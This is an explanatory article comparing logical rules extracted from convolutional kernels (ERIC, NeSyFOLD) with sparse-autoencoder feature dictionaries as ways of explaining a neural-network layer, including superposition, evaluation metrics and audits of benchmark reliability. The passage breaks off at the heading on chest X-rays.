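# Sparse features or discrete symbols as explanations of a neural-network layer

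## What it means to explain a layer

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes the new numbers on. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what a number in the middle of the network will stand for. Explaining a layer means restating its output in terms a person can follow, and somebody has to choose those terms first.

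Two families of explanation differ in the terms they use. One uses symbols that are true or false on a given input and connects them with logical rules. The other uses directions in the layer's output, each present to some degree, and adds them up. Both kinds have to reproduce the network's behaviour closely and use terms that make sense to people. Terms that reproduce the behaviour well can still be hard to understand.

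### What a layer outputs

A convolutional layer, a standard component of image classifiers, consists of kernels, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image or the previous layer's output. At each position, a kernel measures how closely the patch underneath matches its pattern, so it outputs a map with one value per position. VGG16, the image classifier that Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) studied in *ERIC*, has 512 kernels in each of its last six convolutional layers. If each map is 7 by 7, such a layer outputs 25,088 numbers per image.

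A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken it to a shared memory that each layer adds to rather than overwrites. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. It computes neuron values from the token's vector, sets the negative values to zero or applies a similar function, and converts the result into a vector that it adds to the stream.

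For both kinds of layer, "activation" means the numbers that the layer outputs for one input, or for one position or token of it.

An activation of *d* numbers is a vector in a *d*-dimensional space, with one axis for each number. An explanation can use as its units either these axes or directions that combine many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition* when the axes deserve special attention. The axes of the residual stream don't, because a researcher could transform the whole space, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and get a model that computes the same outputs using different axes. Inside an MLP layer or a convolutional network, a non-linear function acts on each axis separately, which makes meaningful directions more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

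A unit is whatever an explanation treats as one word of its vocabulary, such as a kernel, a neuron or a learned direction. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish features from concepts. A feature is a numerical value inside the network or the explanation, while a concept is a quality that someone can describe in words and that an input has or lacks. They call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

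### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many neurons do not meet that definition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires for many unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Any one-word name for this neuron would be misleading, and a rule that used it as a symbol would be true for unrelated reasons.

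The problem is more common in some networks than in others. Elhage and colleagues report that many neurons in the early layers of one vision model have clear meanings, such as detecting curves, whereas such neurons seem rare in large language models. This difference matters for kernel symbols, which come from vision. Townsend and colleagues assume that each kernel stands for one concept but acknowledge that the true relationship may be many-to-many.

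The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must take part in several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a network with superposition as a compressed version of a larger, hypothetical one in which every neuron has a single meaning.

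Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in a very small model. They trained it to compress five features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When the features were active most of the time, the model used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

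Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. Suppose one feature is active with strength 1 and the reader measures every feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. The reading is 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and about −0.81 for the two features on the far side, which the ReLU cuts to zero. The false readings of 0.31 are called interference. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, the reading is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for the absent feature between them, so the reader would identify the wrong feature as active. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, that is, if few of them are active on any one input.

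A space of *d* dimensions holds only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with *d*. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a tighter limit. To recover a list of *n* values (here, the features) of which at most *k* are non-zero, the number of measurements (here, the layer's dimensions) must grow in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*). With 100,000 possible features and 50 active at once, this is about 380, up to a constant factor. Elhage and colleagues add that if a fixed share of all features is active on each input, *k* rises along with *n*, and the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its number of dimensions.

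Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the core results, so the effect in toy models is secure. Its extent in real networks is less certain, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises from small networks and synthetic data. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. A layer can hold exactly as many features as it has dimensions, all at right angles, and still spread each one across every neuron. The neurons are then useless as units of explanation, but rotating the axes would recover clean units.

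### One road, two explanations

Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 to classify photographs from Places365, a large collection of scene images, as desert roads, forest roads or streets. They converted the output of each kernel in the last convolutional layer to true or false by comparing its size with a threshold, and extracted rules from these values. People named the kernels after looking at the images that activated each kernel most strongly. With these names, one rule is "if crowd and no grass, then street". "Crowd" and "no grass" are literals, meaning a symbol or its negation. The rule would be unreliable in general, since crowds also gather on beaches, but it works here because the network only had to distinguish three kinds of place.

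Sparse features would describe the same photograph as a short list of features with strengths. In an invented example, the strengths are crowd 0.9, shopfront 0.6, parked car 0.4 and grass 0.1. Each feature has a weight for the class "street", say 2, 1.5, 1 and −3, and the score for "street" is the sum of strengths times weights, here 2.8. If the grass rises to 0.5, the score falls to 1.6, and "street" may still win. Under the symbolic rule, grass has no effect until it crosses its threshold, and then the rule no longer applies, however large the crowd.

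In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built explanations of this second kind for Places365. They started with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. To turn its 1,024 output numbers into 8,192 features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. For two photographs of junkyards, the most influential feature was "corrosion". The second most influential was "car" for one and "tractor" for the other, matching what each photograph showed.

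A weighted sum appears twice in such a method. The class score is one. The other rebuilds the activation itself:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *x* is the activation, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary (the learned set of directions) and each *f* is the strength of that direction on this input, zero for most of them. What the sum fails to rebuild is lost to the explanation.

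### Where the two vocabularies come from

Rule extraction goes back at least to the 1990s. According to Townsend and colleagues, a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted the early methods into three kinds. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and write rules from its inputs to its outputs, decompositional methods write separate rules for parts of the network such as single neurons, and eclectic methods do some of each. Most of this work used recurrent networks or networks with one or very few hidden layers. It combined quantisation, which maps real numbers to true and false or to a few categories, with the construction of rules over the result. Rules proved harder to extract from deeper networks. Odense (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, searched each layer for rules that hold when at least M out of N listed conditions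 are met. In the inner layers he often found none that were both simple and accurate. At the softmax layer, which produces the final class probabilities, rules over as few as 3 of 128 units often passed 99 percent accuracy.

Dictionaries of sparse features began in neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*. They looked for a set of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild patches of natural images. The patterns they found resemble what simple cells in the visual cortex respond to. Machine-learning researchers took up the idea in the early 2010s and, as Peng and colleagues describe, trained sparse autoencoders directly on images, which produced features such as edges. In 2023 two groups trained them on the activations of language models and reported features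 with meanings as specific as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers".

### Four choices inside one comparison

Each tradition thus arrived with a complete set of habits, and a contest between "symbols" and "features" bundles four decisions together.

| Choice | Rules over kernels | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | a kernel that the network already has | a direction learned from activations |
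| Geometry | a separate axis for each kernel, at right angles to the rest | more directions than dimensions, so they overlap |
| Value | on or off | graded |
| Combination | logical rules | weighted sum |

The entries in a column don't have to occur together. *Codebook Features* (2023) represents a network's hidden activations as a small number of discrete codes that are learned vectors, so on/off units need not be kernels. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) keeps the learned dictionary but forces every strength to be 0 or 1. Principal component analysis learns its directions from data but keeps them at right angles, so it cannot have more units than the layer has dimensions.

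Logical rules can also use learned features as inputs. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote such rules for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In one example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", but an absence rule suppresses "English" when the city is Montreal. When they tested the rules, they used only whether each feature was active, not how strongly, so they changed the features' values as well as the way of combining them.

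This makes headline results hard to compare. On validation images, the logic programs of Townsend and colleagues scored on average about 10 percentage points below the networks they approximated, even with the best choice of layer and rule length. Rao and colleagues' classifier named the right scene for 53.5 percent of Places365 images, against 53.4 percent for a linear classifier on the raw CLIP output. These results don't establish that features work better than symbols, because the logic programs' loss could come from the thresholds, polysemantic kernels or the limit on rule length, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The tasks also differed. Townsend and colleagues approximated an existing classifier for three kinds of road, while Rao and colleagues trained a new classifier for the full range of scenes.

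A fair test changes one choice and holds the other three fixed. This is difficult because the choices interact. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions and strengths together, so when Quirke and colleagues restrict the strengths to 0 and 1, training may also produce different directions.

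## Choosing the tests before the vocabulary

A fair test also needs a measure that applies to both vocabularies, but researchers developed most existing measures alongside only one of them. Those who extract rules count the rules and report classification accuracy, while those who train dictionaries report reconstruction error and have language models grade the features. Anyone who chooses the vocabulary first tends to use the tests that come with it, so it is safer to choose the tests first.

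### Matching the network or matching the truth

Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the network assigns to an input, *g*(*x*) the class that the explanation assigns, and *y* the true label. Over *N* test inputs:

accuracy = (number of inputs where *g*(*x*) = *y*) / *N*

fidelity = (number of inputs where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / *N*

Accuracy and fidelity differ when the network is wrong. Townsend and colleagues show a photograph of a forest road that both VGG16 and their logic program classified as a desert road, perhaps because it contained too few trees to activate the tree kernels. The shared mistake lowers the program's accuracy but raises its fidelity, since an explanation of the network should reproduce this mistake.

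Fidelity has to be measured directly, because similar accuracies don't guarantee that it is high. When the classes were desert road, forest road and highway, the network classified 80.8 percent of validation images correctly and the program 80.7 percent. If their errors fell on the same images, they could agree on 99.9 percent of them. If they never misclassified the same image, they would agree on only 61.5 percent.

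With a dictionary, the comparison can start at the layer itself. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared reconstruction error by the squared distance of the activations from their mean:

FVU = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the dictionary's reconstruction and *x̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a dictionary that always outputs the average scores 1. FVU's weakness is that it weights all directions equally, so an error that doesn't affect the later layers counts as much as an equally large error that changes the network's answer.

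Substitution loss takes the later layers into account. A researcher replaces the layer's activation with the reconstruction, lets the rest of the network run, and measures how much the model's error rises:

substitution loss = *L*(model with *x̂*) − *L*(original model)

For a language model, *L* is the cross-entropy, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.1 in *L* means that the geometric mean of *p* falls to about 90 percent of its former value. Quirke and colleagues use substitution loss as their main measure of performance.

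Although it runs through the network, substitution loss belongs with accuracy rather than fidelity, because it compares both models with the real text. A substitute could do better than the original on some tokens and worse on others, and the loss would come out at zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models with each other. If *p*(*t*) and *q*(*t*) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model give to token *t*, it is

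KL = Σ *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*))

and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. This is the closest thing a language model has to the fidelity score of a rule program.

### What each explanation replaces

Published figures for the two vocabularies cannot be set side by side, because the explanations take over different amounts of the network.

| Explanation | What it replaces | What keeps running |
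|---|---|---|
| Rules from kernels in layer 13 of VGG16 (Townsend and colleagues) | that layer's values and everything after them | the layers before |
| Rules from kernels in layer 8 of VGG16 (Townsend and colleagues) | that layer's values and everything after them, including five convolutional layers | the layers before |
| Sparse autoencoder | one layer's output | every layer before and after |
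| Transcoder | one component's computation, from its input to its output | the rest of the network |

The logic programs' 10-point drop in accuracy thus comes both from thresholding and from replacing the remaining layers with a short list of rules. A sparse autoencoder's substitution loss comes only from what the reconstruction discards, since the original layers still turn the activation into an answer. Those layers may correct or magnify small errors.

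The mismatch grows as the chosen layer moves towards the input. Townsend and colleagues found that accuracy and fidelity generally improved when they extracted rules from later layers. They attribute this to later layers representing more abstract concepts, and to the loss of whatever the following layers would have added when rules are extracted from an early layer. A dictionary at the same early layer would not lose what the following layers add. The scales also differ, and a percentage point in classifying three kinds of road can't be converted into a rise in next-token cross-entropy.

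Odense fits rules one layer at a time instead of extending them to the end of the network. He uses a single rule for each kernel's output map, and its conditions refer to the patch of the previous layer that the kernel reads. This makes his rules closer in scope to a transcoder, which predicts a component's output from its input.

There are two ways to make the comparison even. One is to give the rule-learning algorithm a dictionary's features instead of kernels, so that both vocabularies feed the same kind of program. The other is to turn kernel symbols back into activations. For each kernel, a researcher would average its maps separately over training images where the symbol is true and where it is false, insert the average that matches the symbol's value, and run the later layers. FVU and substitution loss would then apply to symbols too. But each kernel would have only two possible maps,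 and neither would record where the crowd stood in the photograph. A dictionary applied at every position would keep that information, so the test would have to give both vocabularies the same spatial detail.

### Measuring whether the units make sense

Rule extraction has a simple measure of interpretability, the size of the program. Townsend and colleagues count the conditions in all the rules, reasoning that larger programs take longer to read and understand. Their most accurate program, which classifies desert roads, forest roads and streets, has 25 rules with 127 conditions and uses 33 of the layer's 512 kernels. When highways replaced desert roads, the program grew to 34 rules and 185 conditions, and validation accuracy fell from 89.4 to 71.2 percent.

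Program size does not measure whether the conditions are meaningful. Townsend and colleagues labelled one kernel "TreesMisc" because the photographs it responded to had so little in common, yet it adds as much to the size as "crowd" does. For a dictionary, the measure of size is *L*₀, the number of features active on one input. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that an explanation with a thousand terms would be unusable even if every term were clear. Because program size covers all inputs, *L*₀ is more comparable to the length of the rule that applies to a given image, which was at most six conditions in the programs above.

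To test meaning, researchers mostly rely on language models. One model reads examples on which a feature is active and writes a description. A second model sees only the description and predicts where the feature fires. In *detection*, it judges whether a whole passage contains an activation. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether a highlighted token is one that activates the feature. Quirke and colleagues gave the first model 40 passages per feature and tested the second on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 where it did not. They score the answers with *F*₁:

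*F*₁ = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of activations correctly predicted, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses. If the judge finds 40 of the 50 active passages and raises 10 false alarms, *F*₁ is 80/100, or 0.8. A judge that labels every passage active would score 0.67, so 0.67 is a more sensible baseline than zero.

Scores depend heavily on the share of test passages in which the feature fires. If it fires in one passage out of 1,000 in ordinary text, then in a million passages the same judge would correctly flag 800 active ones and wrongly flag 199,800 of the 999,000 inactive ones, giving an *F*₁ of about 0.008. Random sampling doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Wang describe a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random test set will probably contain neither, so a description that covers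 only Socrates gets perfect accuracy if the judge always answers "inactive".

Detection and fuzzing also ignore how strongly a feature fires, which a graded vocabulary is meant to convey along with whether it fires. In an older method, *simulation*, the judge predicts the strength at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Zhang and Wang instead show the judge one weak, one medium and one strong example and ask it to rank them, which it would get right one time in six by guessing. They checked this on 80 synthetic features by pairing each correct description with one that swapped the medium and strong cases. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while tests like detection and fuzzing did so for at most 22. A comparison of graded and on/off units that uses only detection and fuzzing therefore gives the graded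 units no credit for meaningful strengths.

### Units that fail to fire

A description can fit every example on which a feature fires and still mislead, because the feature may not fire on similar inputs. Quirke and colleagues found a feature for words about searching that had perfect detection and fuzzing scores, yet it failed to fire on several instances of those words. The scores didn't reflect this because the inactive passages in the test were random, and few random passages mention searching.

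Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure the problem directly. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, ask it for 10 new ones of the same kind, and record how many of the new ones activate the feature:

sensitivity = (generated texts that activate the feature) / (all generated texts)

The process uses no written description, so a bad description cannot lower the score. Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor generated texts did not cause the low sensitivity. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it. The 82 features are 6 percent of the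 1,347, but the true share could differ because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that stopped firing when the text was shortened, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled.

Low sensitivity particularly harms logical rules because they use negation. If the grass kernel misses half of all grassy scenes, the rule "if crowd and no grass, then street" will treat those scenes as having no grass, whereas in a weighted sum the inactive feature would just contribute nothing.

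For images, human labels can replace the language model. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, convert each feature to on or off and compute its *F*₁ against attributes that people have marked in the images, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. When several features jointly stand for one attribute, the attribute counts as present if any of them is on. Larger dictionaries are more likely to produce a match by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder. The method would work unchanged for kernel symbols, because it needs only true-or-false units and labels, but it ignores how strongly a feature is active.

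Human forced choice also suits both vocabularies. A person looks at images that strongly activate a unit, then sees two new images and picks the one they think activates it more. Blind guessing is right 50 percent of the time. If people either know the answer or guess blindly, a proportion *p* of correct answers means they knew it on 2*p* − 1 of the trials, so 75 percent correct means they knew it on half. The task is easy when the two images come from opposite ends of the unit's range. But a kernel symbol switches at its threshold, and rules depend on that switch, so a test of symbols should include pairs with one image just above the threshold and one just below.

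### Averaging over common and rare units

These scores describe single units, and somebody has to combine them into a score for the whole vocabulary. Suppose three units score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for interpretability and fire on 0.1, 0.1 and 50 percent of inputs. The plain mean is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.70

The frequency-weighted mean is

(0.001 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 0.30

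Over a million inputs, the clear units fire 1,000 times each and the obscure one fires 500,000 times.

The plain mean measures how clear a unit is on average when someone picks it at random from the dictionary. It suits a person who uses the dictionary to look up features, for instance to find one for a rare topic and watch for it. The weighted mean measures how clear a unit is on average when someone picks a random firing, which suits a person who reads explanations of ordinary inputs and meets the third unit in half of them. In Quirke and colleagues' main experiments, the choice of mean decided whether on/off or graded units came out ahead. Rule programs raise the same issue. A few rules may decide most images, so the average length of a program's rules can differ from the average length of the rules that readers meet.

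Frequency ignores strength, so a unit that fires often but faintly gets too much weight. Zhang and Wang use a feature's share of the total activation on an input instead:

*ρ*ᵢ(*x*) = |*f*ᵢ(*x*)| / Σⱼ|*f*ⱼ(*x*)|

Across more than 600 sparse autoencoders, they sorted features by their average share. The language model ranked all three examples correctly 61.8 percent of the time for features in the top quarter, compared with 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap is small, and it was absent in two of the seven types of autoencoder. Real dictionaries are thus seldom as lopsided as the invented one, though in some the ten most frequent features supplied over 30 percent of the activation.

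### How far the scores can be trusted

Recent audits give reasons to be cautious about nearly all the automated scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept. An interpretability score of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions. These results don't prove that trained features are meaningless, since the unconstrained parts of the random versions could still learn.

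Small decisions about procedure also affect the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, on both language models tested. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 percent. Under three of the four measures, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable measure overall, while fuzzing scores changed even when the description was only paraphrased.

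In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, a standard collection for sparse autoencoders, five times on the same autoencoder. The automated interpretability score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of about 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. This score is an average over many features, so the result is consistent with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that averages were fairly steady while the scores of individual features varied much more. The average can support a comparison of two dictionaries under one fixed procedure, but picking out the "most interpretable" features from a single run is much riskier.

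Two other SAEBench tests fared worse. Both delete the features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on simple classifiers. When Chanin deleted 500 features at a time, the scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. He also trained four close variants of one design, three times each, and could confidently tell them apart with only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. If the same is true of the choice between symbols and features, researchers will find it much easier to show that one vocabulary is more faithful than that it is easier to understand.

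### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested kernel rules and a sparse dictionary on the same layer of the same network. The 2026 survey by Sawant and Krejčí covers both in separate sections and reports no shared score. The closest experiments, Quirke and colleagues' study of on/off strengths and Friedman and colleagues' study of rules over learned features, do not include kernels.

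Such a test could be run without a large model, using the last convolutional layer of VGG16 and the road scenes. The same rule-learning algorithm would run once on the 512 kernel symbols and once on thresholded dictionary features, with the same limits on the number and length of rules. The main result would be how well each set of rules agrees with the network on new photographs. A third run, with features from an untrained dictionary, would be essential because a dictionary of 8,192 features has 16 times as many candidate conditions as the kernels do, and some of them will separate streets from forests by chance.

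## Turning kernels into symbols and a layer into rules

Townsend and colleagues have already done half of that experiment. They extracted their rules for VGG16 and the road scenes with a method called ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions). They trained the network from scratch in the ordinary way and did not change its weights afterwards. ERIC reduces each kernel's activation map to true or false, builds a decision tree from these values and rewrites the tree as rules.

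### From a map to a symbol

ERIC starts by reducing each map to one number, its *ℓ*₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values at all positions:

*a* = Σ|*A*ₚ|

Here *A*ₚ is the kernel's output at position *p*. The kernel's threshold, *θ*, is the average of *a* over the training images. The kernel symbol is true for an image if *a* is greater than *θ*, and false otherwise.

Suppose a kernel's norms on four training images are 2, 4, 9 and 1. Their mean, 4, is the threshold. Only the third norm exceeds it, so the symbol is true for the third image and false for the other three, including the second, whose norm equals the threshold.

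This step discards most of the information about strength. New images with norms of 4.1 and 40 both make the symbol true, while one with a norm of 3.9 makes it false, even though 3.9 is close to 4.1. The threshold also depends on which images are in the training set. A fifth training image with a norm of 34 would raise the mean to 10 and switch the third image to false.

The norm also discards position. In a 2 by 2 map, a single 8 in the top left corner gives a norm of 8, and so does a single 8 in the bottom right corner or a 2 in every position. The symbol therefore cannot distinguish a crowd on the left from a crowd on the right, or a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere. This may do little harm for naming a whole scene, but it would matter a great deal for judging which of two objects is in front.

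### From symbols to rules

After thresholding, each training image is represented by a row of 512 true-or-false values and the class the network assigned to it. The tree learns from these assigned classes instead of the true labels, so it imitates the network, including its mistakes.

The tree divides the images by one symbol at a time, choosing the symbol that best separates the classes. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), who applied ERIC to chest X-rays in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure the separation with Gini impurity:

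Gini = 1 − Σ*p*ᶜ²

where *p*ᶜ is the share of images in class *c*. The impurity is 0 if all the images belong to one class. Imagine 50 streets and 50 forest roads, with an impurity of 0.5. The crowd symbol is true for 36 of the streets and 4 of the forest roads. Among these 40 images the impurity is 0.18, and among the other 60 it is 0.36. The weighted average is 0.29, so dividing by "crowd" removes a good part of the mixture. The algorithm tries every symbol in this way, keeps the best one and repeats the process within each branch.

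Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf then becomes a rule. If a path passes through "crowd is true" and "grass is false" and ends at a leaf that contains only streets, the rule is "if crowd and no grass, then street". When a leaf contains several classes, the most common one becomes the rule's conclusion.

Without limits, the tree would keep dividing until it had a separate path for nearly every awkward image. Townsend and colleagues limit its depth, which caps the number of conditions in a rule, and its branching, which keeps it from adding special cases for small groups of images. Both limits reduce fidelity on the training images but make the program readable. They can also help on new images, because a rule that fits only three photographs probably reflects accidents of those photographs.

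Merging rules shortens the program further. If "crowd and grass" and "crowd and no grass" both lead to "street", grass makes no difference, and one rule with the condition "crowd" can replace both. Rules that share some conditions can also be combined with "or", so "crowd and no grass" and "crowd and wall" become "crowd, and either no grass or a wall".

The programs also use default negation, which treats a statement as false unless something establishes that it is true. This is convenient when the rules define when a kernel is on, because nobody has to write separate rules for when it is off. But it can also make the rules wrong when a kernel fails to fire. If the grass kernel doesn't fire on grass that is present, the program treats "no grass" as true.

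### What the programs lose

For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the network classified 94.7 percent of test images correctly and the 25-rule program 90.3 percent. For another set of three classes, the network classified 90.9 percent correctly and its program 69.6 percent. The two networks differed by less than 4 points but their programs by almost 21, so a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well rules over its kernels will work. The average drop from network to program, about 10 points on validation images, doesn't show this variation.

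All these rules go directly from one layer to the classes. Townsend and colleagues also chained layers together, so that rules over one layer's kernels determine the symbols of the next, and those symbols determine the class. This comes closer to describing how the network computes its answer, but the programs grow exponentially with the number of layers. If the rules for each kernel use ten kernels from the layer before, explaining one kernel takes up to 100 kernels two layers back and up to 1,000 three layers back, which is more than the 512 in that layer.

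Errors also accumulate when rules are chained across layers. Suppose the rules predict each kernel symbol correctly 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent. A rule with four such symbols as conditions would then have all four right only 81 percent of the time. Townsend and colleagues lost information as they chained more layers, and in practice ERIC became a method for the last convolutional layer.

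### Rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept the plan of ERIC but changed how it measures maps, sets thresholds and learns rules. They use the *ℓ*₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. This favours concentrated responses: a map with a single 8 still has a norm of 8, but a map with a 2 in all four positions now has a norm of 4. Their threshold is

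*θ* = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

For norms of 2, 4, 9 and 1, the standard deviation is about 3.1 and the threshold 4.6, so an image with a norm of 4.1 would no longer make the symbol true. The formula gives the same threshold as ERIC's when the standard deviation is 57 percent of the mean. Kernels whose norms vary more get a higher threshold, which suits a kernel that responds strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest. A kernel whose norms vary little gets a threshold below their mean, so its symbol is true for most images.

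NeSyFOLD uses a learning algorithm called FOLD-SE-M instead of a decision tree. The algorithm learns general rules and then exceptions to them. Padalkar and colleagues give the example "a bird flies unless it is a penguin". To learn a rule for bathrooms, the algorithm adds conditions that hold for many bathrooms and few other rooms. If the rule still covers some other rooms, the algorithm swaps the two groups and learns a rule for those rooms, which becomes the exception. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. One setting limits how many wrong images a general rule may cover for each right one, and another sets the minimum number of training images a rule must cover.

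The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the class. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta's 2023 workshop version of *NeSyFOLD* includes a program for classifying forest roads, driveways and desert roads with eight rules, two of which are exceptions. The last rule that assigns a class is "forest road if not road2", where "road2" is a kernel that responds to roads. This rule makes little sense on its own because it applies only after the five rules above it have failed, and a reader has to remember those unstated conditions. Counting the conditions in an ordered list therefore understates how much a reader must remember to understand a rule near the bottom.

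Padalkar and colleagues compared the two methods on images of rooms and roads from Places365 and on a German traffic-sign dataset. In the table, "Size" is the number of conditions in the whole program, and the other figures are percentages.

| Classes | Network accuracy (NeSyFOLD's network) | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | ERIC accuracy | NeSyFOLD size | ERIC size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
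| Bathroom, bedroom | 97 | 92 | 93 | 89 | 28 | 52 |
| The same and kitchen | 94 | 84 | 85 | 81 | 49 | 118 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96 | 92 | 94 | 90 | 26 | 127 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89 | 79 | 83 | 75 | 60 | 176 |
| Five kinds of room | 85 | 64 | 67 | 63 | 131 | 171 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70 | 42 | 46 | 36 | 131 | 208 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 418 | 626 |

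NeSyFOLD's programs are smaller in every row, with 43 percent fewer conditions on average. Their advantage in accuracy is harder to interpret because the two methods were applied to different networks. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its figures from earlier papers. Their own VGG16 started with weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On desert roads, forest roads and streets, it was 96 percent accurate, while the network Townsend and colleagues used was 94.7 percent accurate. NeSyFOLD's rules were 4 points less accurate than the network they were extracted from, and ERIC's were 4.4 points less accurate than theirs. Most of NeSyFOLD's 2-point lead could therefore come from a better network.

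The ten-room result warrants more caution. In the workshop version, NeSyFOLD reached only 20 percent accuracy on these classes, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, while ERIC reached 36 percent. ERIC also did slightly better on handwritten digits, at 92 percent against 91. For the 2024 version, Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules from only the 10 percent of images in each class on which the network was most confident. NeSyFOLD's accuracy on the ten rooms rose to 42 percent, probably in large part because of this selection.

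Both methods get worse as the number of classes grows. On the traffic signs, the most telling case, the network was right 98 percent of the time but its rules scored 23 points lower, so a poorly trained network cannot be the explanation. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the decline to the thresholds. They argue that more classes make more kernels matter, and that each kernel loses information when it becomes a symbol.

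The smaller programs probably come more from the learning algorithm than from the new threshold. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) compared two algorithms from this family on tabular data, without a neural network. To predict whether an adult earns less than 50,000 dollars a year, FOLD-SE needed 2 rules and reached 84.7 percent accuracy, while FOLD-R++ needed 13 rules and reached 84.1 percent. FOLD-SE was slower on most datasets. A better rule-learning algorithm can therefore shorten a program even if the symbols are no clearer than before.

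### Rules for chest X-rays

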